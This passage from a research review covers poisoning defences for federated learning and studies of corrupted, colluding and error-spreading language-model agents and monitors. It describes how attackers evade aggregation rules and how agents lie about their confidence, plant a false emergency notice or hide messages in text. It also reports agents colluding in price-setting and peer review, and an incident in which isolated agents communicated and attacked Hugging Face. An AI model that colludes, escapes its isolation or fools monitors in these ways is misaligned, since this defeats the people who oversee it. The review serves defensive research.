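Krum ignores distant updates to guard against collusion. If the server chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, two colluders could control its choice. One would send an extreme value that drags the average of all updates far from the honest ones, and the other would send that average. The average always has the smallest total squared distance to the whole set, so the server would choose the second colluder's update.

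A variant called Multi-Krum keeps several low-scoring updates and averages them, which wastes less of what the honest members have learned.

### Comparing updates with trusted data

A server that sees only the members' updates can't tell which group is honest. Cao and colleagues' method, FLTrust, gives the server a small clean dataset of its own, with fewer than 100 examples in their tests. In each round the server trains on this dataset and compares the resulting update with each member's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Members with a negative similarity get no weight. The server rescales the other updates to the length of its own, so members can't gain influence by sending huge numbers, and then averages them, weighted by similarity.

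FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority. In one test on handwritten digits, 60% of the members were malicious, worked together and had adapted their attack to FLTrust. The model misread 4% of digits, the same as a model trained by plain averaging with no attack. In the same experiments, an attack designed for Krum raised the error of a Krum-trained model from 10% to 90%.

### Distrusting updates that look alike

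Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh designed FoolsGold to defend against Sybil attacks. They first tested an attack on a server with no defence. Ten honest members, each holding the images of one digit, trained a model to read digits. When a fake member joined with images of 1s labelled as 7s, the trained model misread 36% of 1s as 7s. With two fake members, it misread 96%. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

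FoolsGold adds up each member's updates over all rounds and compares the totals. If a member's total points in nearly the same direction as another's, the server gives that member's updates less weight. This should work because fakes with a common goal will send more similar updates than honest members with different data do. The method prevented the attack on 1s even when 990 fakes joined the ten honest members.

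FoolsGold works worst against a lone attacker, which has no partner to resemble. Colluders can also disguise their similarity. Instead of each adding 1 to a parameter, two fake members can send 6 and −4. The sum is still 2, but the updates point in opposite directions. FoolsGold also requires the server to see each member's update, so it can't be used with encryption that reveals only the total.

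### The honest member that has seen a rare attack

Krum and the median trust members that agree with one another, while FoolsGold distrusts them. They therefore penalise different honest members.

Suppose only one of ten monitors has seen a new kind of attack, and its update would change one parameter by 5 to detect it. The other nine send 0. Plain averaging gives 0.5, so the detector begins to learn about the attack. The median gives 0, and Krum will almost certainly choose one of the nine zeros, so with either method the detector learns nothing about the attack. FoolsGold would not penalise the unusual monitor, but it might penalise two honest banks whose customers face the same fraud.

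FLTrust's trust scores depend on which attacks are in the server's dataset. Suppose one parameter governs the detection of common attacks, another governs the detection of a rare one, and the dataset contains only common attacks. The server's own update is (1, 0). A member trained mostly on the rare attack sends (0.5, 2) and gets a trust score of 0.24. A member trained only on the rare attack sends (0, 1) and gets 0, the same score as an attacker.

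In experiments, some of these rules greatly reduced accuracy even without an attack. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared rules on an image task with 1,000 members, whose data differed, and no attackers. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean reached 86.6% accuracy and the median 84.2%, but Krum reached only 46.9%. Multi-Krum did almost as well as averaging in that comparison, but it did badly in the test by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, where each honest member held data from a single class. The fake members' updates resembled one another more than the honest members' updates did, so the rule threw out honest updates.

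Differences between honest members' data also make poisoning harder to detect, because a small malicious change looks like ordinary variation. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *GuardFed* that this makes Krum, the median and the trimmed mean much weaker. Their method scores updates against clean server data, which they enlarge with synthetic examples. For monitors, synthetic examples of rare attacks might fill some gaps in the dataset, but only for attacks that somebody already knows how to describe.

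*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep honest updates that are outliers. The server groups similar updates and then generates artificial ones around the edge of the honest group. If these connect the group to an isolated update, the server readmits that update. The method outperformed earlier rules on two image datasets and one dataset of news articles, including when attackers alternated between honest and poisoned updates. However, the server must know in advance that at least two members are honest. The method also assumes that malicious updates lie further from the honest group than honest outliers do, which may not be true when the outlier comes from the only monitor to have seen a new attack.

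### Tests on network intrusion data

Most of these experiments use images, so tests on intrusion data are more relevant here. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh ran one on a 1999 collection of network traffic with 23 classes, some with over 280,000 examples and others with as few as five. Each of 23 honest members held one class, and five fake members labelled five kinds of attack as normal traffic. FoolsGold blocked the fakes even though they mislabelled different attacks. When a single attacker joined instead, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest member for colluding with it, and the detector became worse at recognising that member's class.

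In a more recent test, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026, *BRFID*) divided CICIDS2017, a standard set of network traffic, among three members so that each saw a different mix of attacks. Each member trained 100 decision trees, which classify traffic by a series of yes-or-no questions. The server combined all 300 trees and classified traffic by their votes. One corrupted member reversed the labels on part of its data.

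| Labels reversed | Accuracy of the attacker's own trees | Accuracy of all 300 trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The steady right-hand column follows almost directly from the design, because the 200 honest trees are nearly always right and the attacker's 100 can't outvote them. A vote of this kind also protects the result in larger networks, as long as honest trees are a clear majority and agree. But the server never averages parameters, so the experiment doesn't test the weakness that Blanchard and colleagues identified. Muallem and colleagues acknowledge this, expect averaging to do worse, and note that their results come from a single run.

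They suggest using the attacker's falling accuracy to expose it. The server would test each member's trees on a shared set of labelled traffic and would notice the attacker once it had reversed 40% of its labels. This would catch a crude attacker, but one that mislabelled only a rare kind of attack, which it planned to use later, would lose very little overall accuracy.

The 84.33% is also surprisingly high. If the attacker reversed 60% of its labels at random, as the paper describes, its trees should mostly have learned the reversed labels and scored well below 50%. The actual poisoning may have been milder than described. Muallem and colleagues also cite an earlier defence based on trust scores that raised accuracy on CICIDS2017 from 84.3% under poisoning to 97.1%, but in that study the members' data were alike.

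### Attackers that never communicate

Many attacks in this literature assume that corrupted members exchange information and send matching updates. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) tested attackers that share a goal but never communicate and don't know which rule the server uses. The table gives the results on handwritten digits when 20% of the members were malicious.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
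|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.0% | 13.6% |
| FoolsGold | 94.8% | 58.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 79.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 82.1% |
| Median | 94.6% | 82.4% |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 88.1% |

Several newer defences did about as badly as plain averaging. The uncoordinated attack usually did more damage than the coordinated attacks that Mouri and colleagues ran for comparison, although an attack tailored to the trimmed mean did more damage against that rule. A network therefore can't rely on detecting corrupted members by looking for communication between them.

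FLTrust held up best across the datasets, and Mouri and colleagues recommend it wherever the server can collect trusted data. But when they skewed the mix of classes in that data, accuracy on a set of shopping records fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. For servers without trusted data, they recommend Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of the members are malicious.

Lee and colleagues looked for a rule with a stronger guarantee. Their method, RandEigen, finds the direction in which the updates differ most, removes the updates furthest out along it, and repeats this until the spread stabilises. The largest error an attacker can cause then depends on how much honest updates vary, but not on the number of parameters. Earlier rules with such a guarantee were too slow for large models. With over 8,000 parameters, RandEigen was more than 300 times faster than one of them, and the gap widens as models grow. In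 tests with up to 20% of the updates corrupted, it neutralised ten known attacks. It lowered accuracy by at most 2% when nobody attacked.

The proof requires that fewer than a twelfth of the updates are corrupted, so a network with one corrupted monitor needs at least thirteen members. It also assumes that leaving out a fair number of honest members would hardly change the average of the honest updates, which is doubtful if only one honest member has seen a certain attack. Lee and colleagues also warn that an attack might succeed without changing any single update much.

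### How many members could an attacker really control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include two Google researchers, think that most of this work exaggerates the danger. Published attacks often assume that at least 20% of the members are corrupted. For a keyboard app with a billion users, 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or build a huge network of hacked ones, keep it hidden, and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. They consider 0.01% a realistic ceiling for members that send manipulated updates, and 0.1% for members that only train on bad data.

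At such shares, the server rarely selects an attacker. In one of the paper's simulations, it chose 50 of 34,000 members in each round. If 0.01% of members are corrupted, each round has about a 0.5% chance of including one, so two or three rounds out of 500 would. Even so, by the paper's own figures, accuracy with plain averaging fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on an image dataset and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. Limiting the length of each update kept the loss to 1 point or less. In the three-number example, a limit of 0.5 would shrink −15.6 to −0.5, and the average would be 0.03 instead of −5.

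Fake members weaken the argument about cost. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) priced each fake at one dollar and simulated attacks on a network of 3,400 honest members whose server limited update length. An attacker could control 20% of the network for $850 and reduce accuracy by 7.5 points, or control 30% for $1,458 and reduce it by 17 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues had set this possibility aside because they thought a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it trains anything jointly. Mouri and colleagues also reject the conclusion of Shejwalkar's group, because malware could corrupt many real devices without linking them together.

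A consortium of a dozen monitors, by contrast, can check who joins, so easily created fake members matter less. But one corrupted member is 8.3% of the network, over 800 times the proposed ceiling, and it takes part in every round because the server always uses all the members. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that under plain averaging, a single manipulated update is enough to stop the model from learning anything further.

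For groups of up to a hundred organisations, they argue that members such as banks and hospitals have contracts and professional security teams, so an attacker would have to break into one and stay there throughout the training, or a member would have to risk prosecution. They therefore simulated only bad data from the organisations' users, and found that it had a negligible effect even with plain averaging. This is reassuring about an agent that plants a few misleading entries in its log, but they measured overall accuracy, which would hardly change if the detector stopped detecting one rare kind of attack.

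The argument about contracts is reasonable for one company, but less so for the group. If each of twelve companies had a 2% chance of a lasting break-in in a year, the chance of at least one would be 22%, and the chance of two or more would be 2%. Those figures assume independent break-ins. If several companies bought their monitors from the same supplier, one tampered software update could corrupt all of those monitors at once. Planning for one corrupted member therefore seems prudent for a consortium of this size, and planning for several makes sense if members share a supplier.

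A dozen members are also few enough for the server to examine each update separately, which would be much harder with thousands of phones. The server could apply each update to a copy of the model and test the copy on labelled cases, with a separate score for every known kind of attack. A member that has seen a new kind of attack could submit a few examples with its update, so that the others could check whether the change helps. Sharing those examples would give up some of the privacy that made joint training attractive.

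## Experiments with corrupted or colluding members in groups of language models

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether groups of language models are subject to the classical limits on how many corrupted members a group can tolerate. In one study, the groups appeared to tolerate far more than the limits allow, and in another they often failed with no corrupted members. In a third, they tolerated as many as the limits allow. Differences in what the studies counted as a corrupted member, and in whether members could check one another's answers, explain most of the conflict.

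### Six malicious members out of seven

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) connected seven agents in several layouts, including a chain, a star and a fully connected network. The agents answered a question, read their neighbours' answers and revised their own. On ten school mathematics problems, groups with six malicious members still reached the right answer 70% to 90% of the time. The classical limit for unsigned messages allows only two malicious members out of seven.

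However, the malicious members weren't trying to mislead anyone. The honest member ran on GPT-4o-mini and the malicious ones on the older, weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The published instructions include a request for a step-by-step solution but no request to mislead the others. Before any discussion, 63% to 71% of the agents' answers were already right. Even if the honest member was always right, the malicious ones must have been right 57% to 67% of the time. A plain majority vote would therefore also have had a good chance of producing the right answer.

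The groups' results varied much more on ten questions from a test of whether models overreact to harmless requests that sound dangerous. Only 23% to 34% of the initial answers were right, and the groups' success ranged from 10% in a star layout with a malicious member at the centre to 90% in a star with the honest member there. Zheng and colleagues had also picked questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong, so neither set of results is strong evidence about ordinary questions.

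In the voting method CP-WBFT, each agent reports its confidence and the group adopts the answer with the highest average confidence. One version took the confidence from a classifier that read the model's internal activity. In a test of that version, only one agent in seven started with the right answer, but the group still chose it on all ten questions in every layout. A majority vote would have failed every time. But the method depends on every member reporting its confidence truthfully, and a corrupted monitor could send a falsely high number.

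### Agreeing on a number

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave agents a task with no right answer. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round the agents proposed a number with a short justification, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and the honest agents all held the same number, which had to be one of their starting numbers.

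With no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Groups running Qwen3-14B succeeded 67.4% of the time, and those running the smaller Qwen3-8B 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Warning the Qwen3-14B agents that malicious members might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. This complicates monitoring, where an operator would normally want to give such a warning.

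Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. With even one malicious agent, the groups' success rate collapsed, mostly because they ran out of time. They rarely settled on an invalid number. Among monitors, stalling can do as much harm as a wrong verdict. For example, if an account stays open until the monitors agree, an attacker can keep it open by preventing agreement.

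An ordinary program would have avoided the timeouts. The malicious agents had to send everyone the same message, so all members saw the same list of numbers. With a rule such as "take the median", the honest members would have agreed on a single number in one round, though not always one that an honest member had started with. The experiment measures how well two small models coordinate by conversation and provides little evidence about the classical limits. Larger models may do much better, and a network of monitors can leave the counting to ordinary software.

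### Scoring the answer instead of the sender

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT against a member that lies about its confidence. The groups usually had four strong honest members, two weaker honest ones and a malicious one that passed on a weak model's answers and claimed complete confidence in them. On 100 competition mathematics problems, the strong members' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 41% and 50%.

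Their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what senders claim about themselves. Each member scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1. It then discards up to F of the answers that scored below its own, starting with the lowest, and uses the rest to revise its answer. The group repeats this for six rounds.

Self-Anchored Consensus adapts the trimming rule of LeBlanc and colleagues to text. The layouts come from the same theory and have enough links that discarding F neighbours can't split the group into isolated parts. Unlike the original rule, Self-Anchored Consensus discards only answers that score badly, so the others keep an unusual answer if they can see that it is right.

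The table compares the two methods with a strong member working alone. The ranges cover different layouts.

| Task and strong model | Malicious members | Strong member alone | Group using reported confidence | Group using its own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 7 | 77–81% | 35–43% | 79–80% |
| 30 everyday reasoning questions, GPT-5 | 1 of 7 | 83–85% | 17–27% | 73–83% |
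| AIME 2025 mathematics contest, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 of 7 | 74–78% | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics contest, GPT-5.6-sol | 3 of 7 | 100% | 10% | 93% |

Self-Anchored Consensus mostly protected an ability that the strong members already had. In the last row, a single GPT-5.6-sol agent would have done slightly better alone than the group did. A network of monitors is worth the extra computation only if it catches more than its best member does, and this method took 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a plain vote. The strong members were also a majority in every test, so the method never had to exceed the classical limit. The malicious members all behaved the same way and didn't adapt to the defence.

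### When a check can replace a vote

Members need to count votes because they can't tell a true message from a false one. If a member can check answers itself, it may need only one honest member to send the right answer, however many others are lying.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) gives limits on how many bad monitors a network of ten can tolerate for different kinds of check. If a correct verdict comes with evidence that anyone can verify, the network needs only one sound monitor, so it can tolerate nine bad ones. If the verdict is a matter of fact but comes without proof, the sound monitors must be a majority, so the limit is four. If honest monitors may legitimately disagree but must still settle on one outcome, the limit is three.

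The three agreement studies broadly fit this explanation. The layout of the network made little difference on school mathematics problems, which a model can rework, but a great difference on the questions about harmless requests, which call for judgement. In the number game, the models had nothing to check, so their reasoning ability did not protect them. Groups that accepted reported confidence instead of checking for themselves did badly.

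The evidence is still indirect because no study varied only how easy the answers were to check. In the 2025 mathematics test, many supposedly malicious members gave correct answers from the start. Scoring also protected the groups on the everyday reasoning questions, which involved no calculation to recheck. In the HMMT test, the strong members began with every answer right but still gave some of them up, so a language model's check is less reliable than a proof.

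When four of the ten monitors are corrupted, a majority vote catches only 12% of harmful agents, because all six honest monitors have to recognise an agent as harmful. If one honest monitor could prove its finding to the rest, the network would catch 99.9%, assuming the monitors' errors are independent.

Anyone can check some findings, such as whether a file matches a known fingerprint or whether a trustworthy log shows an agent opening a password file. But whether the agent was stealing the passwords or doing its job depends on what its owner wanted, which the log may not show. Proving that an agent did nothing harmful is much harder, so a "harmless" verdict usually remains an opinion. Monitors should send evidence when they have it, but they will probably still have to judge well-disguised attacks by counting opinions.

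### Whether the limits apply to language models

The classical limits may not carry over to language models, whose output can vary for the same input. Zheng and colleagues point out that classical agreement methods often assume deterministic members, which always respond to the same input in the same way. Berdoz and colleagues say it is unclear how the guarantees for such members translate to language models. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) adds that classical protocols agree on values that match byte for byte, which language models don't supply. Two models may reach the same conclusion in different words. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that a member can work correctly and still reason differently from the others, so it fits none of the usual categories of fault.

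Monitors can easily avoid differences in wording by choosing between "harmful" and "harmless", and ordinary software can sign and count the verdicts. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents a protocol in which one group of agents writes answers and another scores them. Like classical protocols, it limits how many members can be corrupted, in this case to fewer than half of each group.

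The definition of a Byzantine member also allows for unpredictability, since such a member may do anything, including act at random. A model that unexpectedly gets a case wrong therefore counts as one more faulty member for that case. The impossibility argument with three monitors still applies, because unpredictable behaviour doesn't help a member work out which of the others is lying.

The number of faulty members is much harder to know in a group of language models than in a classical system, where an engineer can estimate how many machines might break down or fall to an attacker. If each of ten monitors misses 30% of harmful agents, three are wrong on an average harmful case before anyone attacks. A majority vote can then tolerate only one corrupted member. Lee and colleagues similarly count weak honest members as faulty. The number of faulty members also changes from case to case, and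 an attacker can look for a case where many monitors fail together.

### Different models, the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced 13% and 33%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

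When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's work, the marking model accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, which weakens the idea that members of a group can protect themselves by checking each other. A monitor that scores another monitor's verdict will likewise accept a wrong verdict if it would have made the same mistake.

Majority voting can also reject a right answer that some members of the group gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

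Two studies directly measured the correlation between the errors of AI judges, which are models that evaluate text or other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula for effective votes, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

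The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and a predicted 94% for independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so a network with the same error rate that acted on them automatically would be wrong about one time in eleven. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped. The established ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the right answers.

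Some of these errors may come from ambiguous questions, since Kohli drew a third of the items from those that people disagreed on most. But human disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers. The study tested leading commercial models and smaller open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

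| Panel | Effective votes, general questions | Majority right, general questions | Effective votes, safety questions | Majority right, safety questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

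On general questions, the three strong judges did better than the more independent panel of eleven, because accuracy mattered more than variety. On safety questions, which are closer to a monitor's work, the mixed panel did best. It led the five open-weight models by only 2.3 points on 300 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance.

On the general questions, leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Gemini models did with one another. Capping the votes of monitors that use the same model would help against copies, but it would not address much of the overlap between different models. Ten monitors whose errors were as correlated as those of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 would be equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. Adding a weaker but different model may increase independence more than adding another leading one.

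Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. An operator therefore has to know which monitors fail together, much as Malkhi and Reiter list the servers that may be faulty at the same time.

Zanolini found that monitors approving an AI agent's actions tend to fail together when they read the same source. Monitors run by ten companies on ten different models may still have little independence if they all rely on one log.

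### Collusion between agents

Shared mistakes produce agreement without coordination, but AI agents have also coordinated in experiments. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several cases. Language models that set prices for competing sellers converged on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Other models could hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and simple forms of this emerged when training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Forbidding collusion didn't prevent it when agents were under pressure to do well at their task.

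The University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that in OpenAI's accident of July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them coordinated an attack on Hugging Face.

One experiment by Rose and colleagues resembles monitors reviewing one another. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds, but a software fault cut their messages short, so neither could see enough to judge. The researchers classed at least one agent's behavior as collusion in 229 of 480 rounds, with agents accepting work they couldn't verify. The agents mentioned coordination in their written reasons in only two of those rounds.

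Rose and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agents colluded deliberately or were poor reviewers. Either way, an operator can learn almost nothing from such approvals. Letting a monitor answer "unable to check" might help, because these agents could only accept or reject.

### Reading collusion from inside the models

Because a transcript may show no sign of collusion, Rose and colleagues looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that detect patterns in these numbers, on committees of four agents choosing between two options. In half the runs, two members had secretly agreed to steer the vote towards the worse option.

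The probe gives each agent a score, and a second step combines the scores into one for the group. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the difference is 1.8, which suggests a colluding pair. This method assumes the number of colluders is known.

The researchers then applied the probes to new situations without retraining them. They measured accuracy by how often a randomly chosen colluding run scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a blackjack game, one player counted cards and signalled to a partner through ordinary table talk. The best method for each of four open-weight models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. A language model that read only the table talk did far worse. The University of Oxford reports that Claude Sonnet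 5, told to look for suspicious behaviour, flagged every game, including the honest ones.

Results were weaker on scenarios such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best method caught 38% of the colluding runs. If one group in a hundred colluded and an operator checked 10,000 groups, the detector would flag 38 colluding groups and 99 honest ones, so about 28% of its alarms would be right. The 1% rate is uncertain because the test included only 36 honest runs.

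The probes did worst when nobody had told the agents to collude. In rounds where agents reviewed each other's work, the best of five methods scored 0.73, and three did no better than guessing. The probes may partly detect whether an agent has received secret instructions, since only colluders received them in the training runs. A later study, which Rose and colleagues cite, found that the probes still ranked runs fairly well when colluders knew about the monitoring, but the share caught at a fixed threshold could fall sharply.

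Probes also need access to a model's internal activity. Developers have this for their own models, and so does anyone running an open-weight model, so a company could use probes on a large team of its own agents. But in a network of ten companies, each would have to report its own monitor's score, and a corrupted company could send a false score, just as a corrupted agent can lie about its confidence. A hub that ran all ten monitors could read the scores directly, but an attacker who broke into the hub would control every monitor.

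## Experiments on errors spreading between AI agents

A group of AI agents can settle on a false statement even if every member is honest. Suppose a monitor misreads a log and writes in the network's shared notes that an account's owner has approved its large transfers. A second monitor reads the note, judges the next transfer harmless, and adds that it fits the earlier approvals. A third sees that the two notes agree and closes the case, although both rest on the same misreading.

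*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in agents with long-term memory, where stored errors "later reappear as apparent corroboration". In this process, agents draw new conclusions from a false premise instead of copying a verdict, as they would in an informational cascade. The error's wording can therefore change at every step, and a search for repeated text may miss it.

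### When an agent counts as affected

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the spread of errors between agents in measurable terms. It tracks one false claim, small enough to check by itself. An agent adopts the claim if its output asserts the claim or reaches a conclusion that depends on it. Quoting the claim to reject it doesn't count.

Agent i's adoption probability in round t is sᵢ(t), which the researchers estimate from repeated runs. The average over all n agents is the share of the group affected:

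S(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(t).

The group has reached false consensus when S(t) stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. With a threshold of one half, six of ten monitors relying on the claim for that many rounds would qualify, but a brief spike would not.

Two parameters drive the spread. β is the chance that one neighbour's output leads an agent to adopt the claim in the next round, and δ is the chance that an adopter drops it:

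sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))].

The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. For five fully connected agents, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37. At that value, an agent adopts a claim 37% of the time if one neighbour has adopted it, 60% if two have and 84% if all four have. In the model, these probabilities are the same whether the neighbours confirmed the claim independently or copied it from the same source.

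That estimate comes from a test in which agents passed on a meaningless codeword, so it measures copying more than belief. The model's curves matched the data closely, but a model with two adjustable parameters can easily fit data from five rounds. On logs of actual attacks, the model's typical error was about 17 percentage points.

The model also gives a rule for early growth. A claim should multiply if βρ > δ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix recording who reads whom. It measures how strongly a layout feeds messages back into itself, and is 4 for five fully connected agents, 2 for a hub with four workers, and 0 for a one-way chain. The rule therefore never predicts growth in a chain, yet the codeword passed down a chain one agent at a time, with hardly anything stopping it, and reached 92% of the agents. Xie and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, and this result shows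 that a low ρ doesn't make a layout safe.

### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then ran groups of three or four agents in six common software frameworks. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source in the first agent's instructions. In five frameworks, every agent adopted it in every run, and in the sixth an average of 89% did. Some groups included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably help.

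The layouts differed mainly in how fast the notice spread. In chains it advanced step by step. In hub layouts it reached all the workers at once after the hub had adopted it, and in shared conversations it reached nearly every agent within three messages. The starting point also affected how far errors spread. In the two hub frameworks, a false claim planted at the hub reached all the agents, while one planted at a worker reached only 10% of them in one framework and 16% in the other. Workers in these frameworks receive one another's information only through the hub, so a hub that passes on little limits the spread of a worker's false claim.

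This test gave the error unusual authority, because an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions. In a second set of tests, an attacker could only insert an ordinary message. The false claim alone corrupted at most 12% of final results, except in one combination of framework and task, where it corrupted 47%. Attributing it to company policy or an administrator raised the share to 85–100% in five frameworks. Presenting it as an emergency security patch raised the share to 77–100%.

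The exception was CrewAI, a hub framework, at 32% to 52% with either disguise. LangGraph, which also has a hub, was close to 100%, so how the software passes on messages evidently matters as much as the shape of the network. The fake emergency is the more worrying disguise for monitors, because a genuine alert about a new attack also reads like an emergency.

Xie and colleagues also argue that groups become harder to correct over time. Corrections at steps two, four and six came after 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work. But this measure counts contaminated work done before the correction, so it would rise even if late corrections worked just as well as early ones.

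### Groups that damped errors

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found the opposite tendency. They ran 500 short chains of agents using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, in which each agent read the question and all earlier answers before writing its own. In chains of three, a score for false or unsupported claims fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%, so the later agents seem to have removed some true content along with the errors.

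The two results are compatible. Jamshidi and colleagues had chains of models write about subjects such as photosynthesis and DNA, which the models' training covers well enough for them to detect a mistake. No model can use its training to check whether a company has moved a data source. An alert about an attack that only one monitor has seen is much closer to the claim about the data source.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested how the agents' layout and an error's starting point affect accuracy on questions that require facts from several documents. They used three Qwen models in six layouts. Putting an error into the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Giving the error to just one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

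The other agents still had sound input when the error was smaller, which probably explains much of the difference from Xie and colleagues' results. The measures also differ, and an agent can repeat a false claim while the group still gives the right answer. The large drop is the more relevant figure for monitors that all read the same log.

An error in the shared input can reduce accuracy much more in some layouts than in others. With the model Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents exchange messages directly, but only from 34% to 28% in a layout where agents revised their work after feedback. Accuracy was low even without errors, so better models may behave differently.

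Yu and colleagues also tried to use the agents' individual behaviour to predict the damage. They ran each case twice, once with an error and once without, and an AI judge scored how much every agent's input and output had changed. These scores give each agent a response factor, which is how much of an incoming error it passes on. The method multiplies the factors along each path and adds up the results. For example, if agent A passes on half of an error and agent B passes on 80% of what it gets from A, 40% reaches the end of that path. A second path carrying 30% brings the total to 70%. The full version uses matrices because one kind of error can turn into another, as when an irrelevant remark leads to a false statement.

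The predictions ranked the test conditions well, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured damage, where 1 is a perfect match. A regression that ignored the steps in between averaged 0.47. The predictions were much less useful for estimating the size of the damage. Their average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. An operator could use the method to choose between two layouts, but shouldn't rely on it to forecast how many verdicts a false alert will spoil.

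Xie and colleagues' model gives every agent in a group the same β, so it can't be used to identify a weak member. The response factors can be used for this, but they describe errors that the researchers chose, whereas an attacker would look for an error that the agents pass on unchanged.

### Why colleagues let an error pass

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from public collections, most of them by two systems in which a manager directs other agents. The errors typically entered in the first fifth of a run. Agents reused the wrong information a median of five recorded times between an error's origin and its visible symptom. Usually, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and then an agent acted on it.

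In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the wrong information. A manager might notice that the group was going in circles and change the next step, but keep the belief that had caused the loop.

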